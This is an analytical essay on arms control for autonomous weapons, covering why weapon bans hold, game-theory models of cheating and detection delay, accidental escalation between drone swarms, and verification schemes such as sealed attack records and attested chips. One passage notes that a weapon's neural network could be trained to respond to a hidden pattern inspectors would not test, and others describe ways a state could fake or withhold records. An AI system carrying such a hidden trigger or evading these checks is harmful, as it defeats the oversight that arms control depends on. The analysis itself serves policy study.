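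### What separates the three cases

Scharre and Lamberth explain the success of a weapons limit by how much states want it and how practical it is. How much states want a limit depends on how they weigh the weapon's military value against how horrible they find it. Whether the limit is practical depends on a clear line, forces able to comply, some way to see what other states are doing, and how many states must agree. The table applies these criteria to the three agreements and to autonomous weapons.

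| | Submarine rule | Landmine ban | Blinding laser ban | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Very high against a country that lives by sea trade | Moderate, and higher for a country expecting a land invasion | Low, since other weapons do the job | High against missiles and behind a jammed front |
| Clarity of the line | Poor once merchant ships carry guns and radios | Good | Good | Poor for "human control", better for a ban on targeting people |
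| Horror | Strong when passengers drown | Strong, because mines kill civilians for decades | Strong | Strong for attacks on people, weak for attacks on missiles |
| States needed | A few naval powers | Many | Perhaps a few dozen with the technology | Many, since the parts are cheap and civilian |
| Ease of detection | Survivors can report an attack, but not easily prove what their ship did first | Mines stay in the ground, but stocks are easy to hide | Doctors would see the injuries | Hard, since the same drone can work either way |

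Military value matters most in their account. The submarine case fits, and so do nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible than gas but which their owners have refused to give up. But gas has military value too, because it forces an enemy to fight in masks, and the main powers in Europe still didn't use it against each other's armies in the Second World War. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that "no gas" worked because it was simple, while "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom that the two sides couldn't have negotiated in the middle of a war.

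Scharre and Lamberth find the same pattern more widely, with complete bans mostly doing better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. An earlier CCW protocol let armies use mines if they marked the minefields, and many ignored that requirement. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions look simple because their drafters put the exceptions into the definitions. For example, a shell with two heavy, self-targeting warheads can fall outside the definition of a "cluster munition". The weaker record of conditional rules is discouraging for the Geneva text, which mostly regulates how armies use autonomous weapons. A ban on weapons that select people as targets would be much closer to a complete ban like "no gas", but armies fighting infantry might value such weapons highly.

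Three cases cannot show which criterion decides the outcome. Blinding lasers do well on nearly all the criteria, so the ban might have held for any of several reasons. The reasoning can also become circular, because once states have given up a weapon, it is easy to conclude that it had little value. Judgments about whether a ban has succeeded can also change. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth rated the landmine ban "generally successful, with some exceptions", but warned that countries near Russia might reconsider.

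### How long can cheating go unanswered?

Scharre and Lamberth think fear of the enemy's reply restrains armies in war more than fear of the law does. Game theorists study this with a repeated game, such as one in which two states choose in each round whether to hold back or arm. A state gets 5 points if it arms while the other holds back, 3 if both hold back and 1 if both arm. In a single round, a state always does better by arming. If the game continues, a state might hold back because, if it arms, the other will arm in reply and both will get 1 point in every later round.

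The reply takes time, since the other state must first notice. Let k be the number of rounds in which the cheat gets away with it, and let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. If both hold back for ever, each gets

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w)

A state that cheats gets 5 for k rounds and 1 in every round after that, which adds up to

(5 − 4wᵏ) / (1 − w)

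Holding back is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4wᵏ, or

wᵏ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

The value of w has to be at least 0.5 if the other side replies after one round, 0.79 after three, and 0.93 after ten.

For a government with a w of 0.7, holding back is worth 3 / 0.3 = 10. If its rival would catch it after one round, cheating is worth about 7.3, so it keeps the agreement. If its rival would need three rounds, cheating is worth about 12.1, so it breaks the agreement. Only the time cheating goes unnoticed differs between the two cases, not the weapon or the government's character, which is why faster detection matters so much for software.

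The weight w also covers the chance of having a next round that matters. A government that sees a 40 per cent chance of losing the war before then can't put w above 0.6. The gain from cheating can also grow in wartime. If being the only side to cheat is worth 9 instead of 5, the threshold for w rises from 0.5 to 0.75 with a one-round delay, and to 0.91 with a three-round delay. Both changes fit the war at sea, where national survival was at stake and submarines proved to be one of the best ways to starve an island.

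The calculation assumes that nobody mistakes an accident for cheating. In the first year of the Second World War, Britain and Germany both tried to avoid bombing each other's cities, though British raids on industry were so inaccurate that many bombs hit homes. On 24 August 1940 several German bombers lost their way at night and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Germany then began the Blitz. If such a mistake has a 5 per cent chance in each round and retaliation never ends, restraint lasts 20 rounds on average, even between two honest governments. Retaliating for a few rounds and then offering to stop would limit the damage, but it would also reduce the penalty for cheating.

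The landmine case also needs a payoff for a state that holds back while its rival arms, set here at 0. If the rival will arm whatever the state does, the state gets 0 by holding back and 1 by arming. With these payoffs, arming is the better choice however patient the state is, because there is no mutual restraint to lose.

But the value of 0 for holding back alone is an assumption, and it was probably wrong for many years for the countries near Russia. When an invasion seemed remote, mines were of little use to them, while membership in the treaty brought goodwill and kept mines out of their own fields. Holding back alone may then have been worth 2, more than the 1 they would have got from arming. The invasion of Ukraine lowered that value. Norway, which has a short and thinly populated border with Russia, seems to have judged that staying in the treaty was still worthwhile.

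### Machines that start a fight by mistake

Some weapons could endanger their owner even if the enemy has them too, or because it does. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that this is true of autonomous weapons. They imagine a crisis in which two countries have swarms of these weapons close together. Each side's software has to react to an attack within a split second or risk losing the swarm. One side's software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, or a sudden turn for the start of an attack, and fire, and the other side's software would then respond to a real shot.

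This could grow quickly if, for example, each side's software answered every shot with two. One mistaken shot would lead to two, then four, then eight, and the tenth reply would be 1,024 shots. If each reply took half a second, the tenth would come five seconds after the mistake, half the time that an officer in the earlier ship examples needs to judge one missile. Real swarms would run out of ammunition or targets first, but by then the two countries might be at war.

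Both programs in this example work as their designers intended. The trouble comes from their interaction, which nobody can test beforehand because rivals do not share their software. Altmann and Sauer point to two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million in 2011. They also cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading, but no authority could halt two hostile swarms.

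People used to have more time to catch such errors. During the Cold War, both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, including one that came after someone fed a training tape into an early-warning system. Missiles would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, which was long enough to check the warnings.

The argument is plausible, but so far it rests on analogies. Trading programs interact all day, while hostile swarms might rarely meet. Russia and Ukraine have both used drones that choose targets, with no known runaway exchange. However, those drones attack things on the ground and do not react to one another, and the two countries were already at war. Altmann and Sauer belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which favours a ban.

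If they are right, the payoffs change. Suppose that an accidental war costs each side 100. The table subtracts the expected cost from the earlier payoffs. (The risks are invented.)

| Chance of accidental war in each round | If the rival holds back | If the rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hold back 3, arm 5 | Hold back 0, arm 1 |
| 2% if both arm | Hold back 3, arm 5 | Hold back 0, arm −1 |
| 3% if one arms, 6% if both do | Hold back 3, arm 2 | Hold back −3, arm −5 |

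With no risk of accidents, a state does better to arm in any single round. In the middle row, a state does better to hold back if its rival arms, because a second swarm would add more danger than advantage. This is close to the view of Altmann and Sauer, who expect runaway escalation only when both sides have such weapons. But if its rival holds back, a state does better to arm. Each would like to be the only one with a swarm, and might rush to deploy first and leave the other to back down.

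Mutual arming is now worth −1, which also changes how the threat of a reply works. With a one-round delay, the threshold for w falls from 0.5 to 0.33. But the threat is harder to believe, because a state that carries it out gets −1 when it could hold back and get 0.

The bottom row is the only one in which a state does better to hold back whatever its rival does. This requires a weapon dangerous enough to start a war even when the other side has only human crews, for instance by shooting down an airliner or a patrol aircraft in a crisis. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 make such errors plausible. A government that believes it is in this position should keep people in charge of its weapons for its own sake, even without a treaty or inspectors.

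### The deterrence reply

Defence officials often answer that being the weaker side is the real danger. In a 2016 speech that Altmann and Sauer quote, Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only when events moved too fast for humans to react. He added that a rival might be more willing to delegate such decisions, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. On this view, the game's 0 for holding back alone is far too high. If a state without fast weapons would lose a war to one that has them, the figure might be −10, and arming would then be better than holding back, even with the accident risks in the bottom row.

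Some historical evidence suggests that a country that renounces a weapon completely may lose the threat that keeps its enemy from using it. Germany bombed Warsaw in 1939, when Poland could barely strike back, but was much more careful about bombing Britain. Before the 1925 ban on gas took effect, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. They kept stocks of gas, and Germany did not use gas against powers that could respond in kind.

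But restraint in the Second World War relied on keeping gas in depots rather than deploying it at the front. Leaders controlled the stocks centrally, and any use would have been obvious. The deterrence argument therefore supports developing autonomous weapons and being able to field them quickly. It gives much less support to deploying them first, and none to placing swarms beside an opponent's in a crisis, where they are most likely to start a war nobody wanted.

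A country can also retaliate with a different kind of weapon. Copying a drone like the V2U does not protect a country from it, and the country can deter such attacks with missiles, aircraft or drones steered by people, if these do the attacker enough harm.

Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, accepts that states will find the military value of autonomous weapons hard to give up but still thinks the risks outweigh it. He and Altmann had earlier considered an agreement among the leading powers to keep swarms apart or to put nuclear forces off limits to autonomous attack, but thought it unlikely because the powers would lose too much capability. A rule limited to nuclear forces looks more promising. It would need only the nuclear powers and perhaps a few others, the line is fairly clear, and each of them badly wants its own missiles and submarines left alone. Each would still want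 to know whether a person was controlling another power's drones near its submarine bases.

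## Checking whether weapon software obeys a limit

A nuclear power could not tell by looking at a rival's drones whether a person was controlling them. A drone with the same airframe, camera, radio and computer can wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, depending on its software. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, sees little hope in inspecting that software. Armies would consider inspections far too intrusive, and an army that allowed them could load a different version soon after the inspectors left.

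Inspectors of earlier weapons had something to watch or measure. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, checking that no truck leaving it carried a banned SS-20 missile. The permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside but had a different arrangement of warheads, so inspectors measured neutrons to tell them apart. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, know of no comparable measurement for AI.

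### What inspectors would find in the code

If a state opened its drone software to a rival's inspectors, they could probably find the step that stops the weapon from attacking until an operator approves, because that step is usually ordinary code. But an autonomous version would use the same detector, and changing one setting might remove the approval step.

Inspectors can learn little from the hardware either. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that inspectors look for AI chips and trace which parts of a weapon those chips control. This would work for a weapon that has no legitimate reason to carry such a chip, but a piloted drone may need one for navigation or terminal guidance.

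The learned part of the software is a file of numbers, about seven million in a small version of the V2U's reported detector. Inspectors could test it on thousands of pictures, but they could not tell from the numbers what else would trigger it. A developer could train it to respond to a rare pattern that no inspector would think to test. Researchers are trying to translate such networks into parts that people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

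### Sealing a record of each attack

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed that states keep evidence that a person ordered each attack, and that an international treaty body later check a selection of this evidence. This would avoid the need to prove that a weapon is unable to attack on its own.

The scheme depends on a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. A simplified version treats the file as one long number and keeps the remainder after division by 97. A file that reads 20,461 has the fingerprint 91, and changing its last digit to 2 changes the fingerprint to 92. This version is easy to cheat, because adding 97 to the file gives 91 again. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint, or to work out the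 file from the fingerprint. A state can therefore hand over the fingerprint of a secret video today and the video next year, and anyone can check that they match.

Here is how one attack on a truck might go, with invented times:

1. At 14:05:10 the truck appears on the operator's screen. The console records what the screen shows, along with a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The operator and the commander have each used a physical key that carries an identity code.
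2. At 14:05:22 the operator selects the truck and orders the attack. The console takes the stretch of recording that ends with this order and computes its fingerprint.
3. A tamper-proof device on the console stores the fingerprint and the time. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box", because its design is public. The console also sends both items to a second glass box on the drone.
4. At 14:05:24 the drone fires a missile. Its glass box notes the time and a fingerprint of the drone's own data.
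5. Inspectors collect the fingerprints and times on regular visits. The army keeps the recordings.
6. Months later someone alleges that the drone attacked by itself. The treaty body asks for the recordings, computes their fingerprints again and compares them with the stored ones.

Matching fingerprints show that nobody has altered the recordings since the attack. The two times show that the order came before the shot, and the console's fingerprint in the drone's box shows that the console and drone were in contact. If the fingerprints differ, or the army cannot produce the recordings, it has to explain why.

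In his 2024 update, Altmann also proposes that the treaty body pick some attacks at random and ask for their recordings, usually within about a year. Investigators would look for reactions too fast for a person, and for swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could direct. He expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armies already record their remote attacks. But he writes that the scheme still needs development and testing, as well as a systematic study of how a state might cheat.

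### Ways to cheat, and honest failures

The simplest way to cheat is to use drones without glass boxes. Suppose that 5 per cent of an army's attacks are autonomous. If every attack left an accurate record, inspectors who opened 59 records at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one autonomous attack, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.95. But a cheating army would file records only for the attacks that its operators ordered, and the inspectors could open 10,000 of those without finding an autonomous attack. They would instead have to choose 59 craters or wrecks and ask for the record of each. They would need to reach each site and establish whose weapon it was.

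A fingerprint also proves only that a recording has not changed since the army sealed it. The army owns the camera and the console, so it could stage the scene or feed in a generated video beforehand. Gubrud and Altmann accept that proving a particular person gave the command is difficult. Convincing fake video is far easier to make now than in 2013.

The scheme is better at detecting reflexive approvals, because the recording would show what the operator looked at and for how long. Whether a one-second glance counts as a violation depends on how strict the rules are. Gubrud and Altmann want a strict rule that requires the commander to be able to judge the target without relying on the machine's recognition. A pilot who can hardly see a vehicle a kilometre away and trusts the box the software draws around it would not meet that requirement.

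Some mistakes happen before an operator reviews a strike. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in the Iranian city of Minab, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, cite a Military Times investigation that identified the likely cause as outdated data in the Maven system, which still classified the site as a military compound. A sealed record of the launch might show an officer properly approving a strike on a military compound. To find the error, investigators would also need the history of the target file.

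Even an honest army has reason to keep its recordings secret, because they would reveal how well its sensors work and how its crews operate. CNAS (2022) points out that openness can reassure a rival but also expose one's own weaknesses. Waiting a year to share the recordings helps less in a war like the one in Ukraine, which has lasted more than four years. Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief who stole the treaty body's database would get only gibberish. The fingerprints would be unreadable, but the times stored beside them would show when and how often an army attacked.

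Many of today's drones also destroy their glass boxes when they blow up. Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the control station just before the attack, but jamming is most likely to cut the link at that point. If a pilot locks onto a truck from 1 km away and then loses contact, the console has a full record of the order but no record of the last 50 seconds. It would not show whether the drone swerved to another vehicle. A state that had let its drones choose targets on their own could also blame jamming for the missing drone data.

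In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a post written with Altmann, Gubrud (2014) expects the chance of exposure to be enough to deter violations. That seems too hopeful for a country fighting for survival, which may care little about what inspectors find later. The scheme is more promising for large, reusable drones that have good radio links and make few attacks, such as those patrolling near a rival's submarine bases. Altmann also suggests that states could try it voluntarily before any treaty, with a trusted go-between holding the fingerprints.

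### Chips that prove what they ran

Newer proposals would have the weapon's own computer prove which software it used. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a civilian development board whose small processor has a protected area. A checker sends the board a one-off challenge. The protected area monitors the program as it runs, stops it if anything interferes, and then signs a statement linking the challenge, the program, the neural network and the result. The checker can then confirm that a particular network produced the result from the real camera input, without seeing the picture.

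The proof added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 per cent, so the whole run took about 1.2 seconds. A drone that handles 30 images a second would need a much faster chip, but the proof itself adds little time. Purely mathematical proofs, which do not need a trusted chip, take far longer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a test in which proving a single run of a large language model took 803 seconds. A small image detector should take much less time, but a truck at 50 km/h travels 11 km in 803 seconds.

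The method that Kiri and colleagues tested is therefore limited less by speed than by its security assumptions. The researchers assume that the network's supplier is honest and that nobody physically tampers with the chip. That is reasonable for a company that sells medical sensors, but under an arms agreement the suspect state supplies the network, owns the chip and has laboratories that can take it apart.

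Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, try to address the problem of a dishonest owner. They propose that rival states agree on the design of a guard processor for AI chips, put it in a tamper-resistant case and oversee its production together. Most of their plan concerns data centres, but they also suggest, as a speculative idea, that such a chip might be used to prove that a drone requires a human in the loop. An army could swap the chip for an unrestricted one when war came, and a rival would have to check the installation without learning too much about the drone.

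Spot checks at the factory would be more likely to catch large frauds than small ones. In Aarne and Petrie's example, inspectors examine one chip in a thousand, which gives them a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 doctored chips. With 100 doctored chips, enough for 100 drones, the chance falls below 10 per cent.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that ties each AI system to a legally responsible person, with software that checks the system's actions against machine-readable rules as it acts. The paper includes a version for armed forces but lists testing as an open question. The scheme would probably be more useful to an army that wants to control its own weapons than to a rival that wants proof that those weapons obey a limit.

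### Limits that people can see

Another way is to limit something physical. Sauer doubts that counting rules can work, because almost any weapon could have autonomous functions. A limit could still cover all armed drones of a certain type, whatever software they run. Altmann would have preferred to ban every armed uncrewed vehicle, since inspectors can see bomb bays and gun mounts. But around 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon.

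| Limit | What would reveal a breach | What an army would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Number of armed drones | Counts at factories and bases, satellite images, purchases of parts | Mass attacks, including those with pilots |
| Range | Wrecks found too far from any launch site, size of battery or fuel tank | Strikes on depots and supply roads |
| Endurance | Radar tracks, size of battery or fuel tank | Long waits for hidden radars or moving vehicles |
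| Warhead | Wrecks, unexploded drones, craters | Attacks on larger or better protected targets |
| No autonomous attacks on people | Wounds and videos, together with a wreck that shows no operator took part | Unattended attacks on infantry |
| A working radio or cable link | A wreck with no modem, antenna or cable | Attacks through jamming |

A limit on how long a drone can fly reduces harm even if its software doesn't do what its owner claims. In the earlier farmland example, the expected number of wrong attacks was 55 for a nine-hour search and four for a half-hour search. A drone whose battery lasts half an hour cannot make the longer search, whatever its code permits. Investigators can also estimate endurance from a wreck. For example, a 300 watt-hour battery that feeds a 200-watt motor lasts 90 minutes at most. However, such a limit would require armies to give up weapons like the Harpy.

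The number of weapons is harder to check. At Votkinsk, inspectors could watch the gate of a single factory for large missiles, but Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, many of them small enough to carry by hand. Aarne and Petrie think a promise not to build up huge drone fleets would be fairly easy to verify, but they worry that a country could quickly convert its civilian drones. A cap therefore makes more sense for big, long-range aircraft than for FPV drones.

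A rule requiring a communications link leaves the clearest evidence, since anyone who recovers a drone like the later V2Us can see that it has no modem. Mass use also helps investigators. An article in Lawfare points out that armies that need huge numbers of drones also lose huge numbers, and that the wrecks may hold flight logs, images and video. But Gubrud notes that having a link does not prove that anyone uses it. An army could evade the rule by fitting a cheap modem to every drone and leaving it switched off. The rule would also be most burdensome behind a jammed front.

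Attacks on people are easy to document but hard to classify, because human pilots also attack soldiers with drones every day, and the breach depends on whether a pilot or the software chose the victim. A list of target types in a drone's code is weak evidence by itself. The standard download of the V2U's reported detector recognises 80 kinds of object, including "person", and a developer may have left that list unchanged. Combining two limits would help. If drones without a link to an operator could carry only armour-piercing charges, anyone who found one with a casing packed with steel balls would know the rule had been broken. An army that wanted such drones only for hunting tanks would give up very little by accepting this rule.

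### Reviews at home and investigations afterwards

Article 36 requires a state to review the legality of a new weapon before fielding it. The state carries out this review itself, so it does not have to reveal secrets to other states, but rivals learn little from it. At a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies*, one speaker urged states to start reviewing early in a weapon's development and to look closely at where they would use it and at data on its likely effects.

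Digital fingerprints could make these reviews more useful to outsiders. CSET suggests fingerprinting approved software with a hash so that inspectors can notice later changes. A state could deposit the fingerprint of every version its lawyers had reviewed, and investigators who recovered a drone could check its software against those records. A mismatch would show that the army had fielded a version it never registered. If the drone's computer had burnt or its files were encrypted, investigators would have nothing to compare. An army that retrained its detector every week could file a new fingerprint each time with almost no effort, but its lawyers and testers could hardly review and test each version in time.

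A government buying a weapon has more leverage to check its software than a rival government does. The Future Society, a policy organisation, writes that African governments often cannot independently check the software in the weapons they buy. It wants them to set conditions in their purchase contracts and build regional capacity to test for compliance. They could do both without waiting for a treaty.

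Investigators can also work backwards from an incident. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown explained in detail why the Patriot's computer had misidentified the jet, but Britain and the United States were allies. An enemy would have strong reasons not to cooperate. Even if a treaty gives states the right to investigate, they might never use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand "challenge inspections" of one another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that none has ever taken place.

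### What a rule does when nobody can check it

A treaty on weapon software would not be unusual if it lacked inspections. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

States regularly respect some weapons bans even though nobody inspects for compliance. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and blinding lasers. A ban also affects people inside the government that accepts it. If a state has banned drones that select people as targets, its defence ministry cannot openly order them and its instructors cannot teach crews to use them. A secret programme would need extensive testing, which Gubrud and Altmann think would be hard to hide. An engineer who came across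 the programme would also know that it was illegal.

Suppose that 200 people know about such a programme and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that it stays secret for the year is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 per cent. In a country where leakers face prison or worse, each person's chance of exposing it might be 0.1 per cent, and the chance that it stays secret would be 82 per cent. Both rates are invented. The same rule therefore constrains an open society much more than a police state.

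The Biological Weapons Convention is evidence for the view that unverified rules bind only honest states. It has no formal verification, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls it notoriously violated. Altmann adds that fear of cheating can lead even honest governments to keep banned weapons in secret. The earlier payoff calculation also showed that cheating becomes more attractive the longer it goes unnoticed. The UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters found that transparency alone is no longer enough to hold states to account (United Nations, *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters*, 2026). It plans to make full recommendations in June 2027.

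Blame still has some effect. Wan and colleagues argue that, because of the cluster munitions treaty, using these weapons damages a state's reputation, even if the state never joined. But Russia and Ukraine have both used them, so both were evidently willing to accept that damage while at war.

How much cheating a limit can survive depends on how much a country loses by obeying it while its enemy does not. A country that gives up drones that select people as targets can still fight infantry with piloted ones, so an enemy's secret programme would hurt it only moderately, and it could keep the limit without much proof that the enemy was complying. If it gave up all autonomous attacks behind a jammed front, it might lose control of the enemy's supply roads, and it would probably abandon the limit as soon as it suspected cheating. For those weapons, a limit on batteries or warheads, which can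 be checked in a wreck, has a better chance of lasting than a promise about code.
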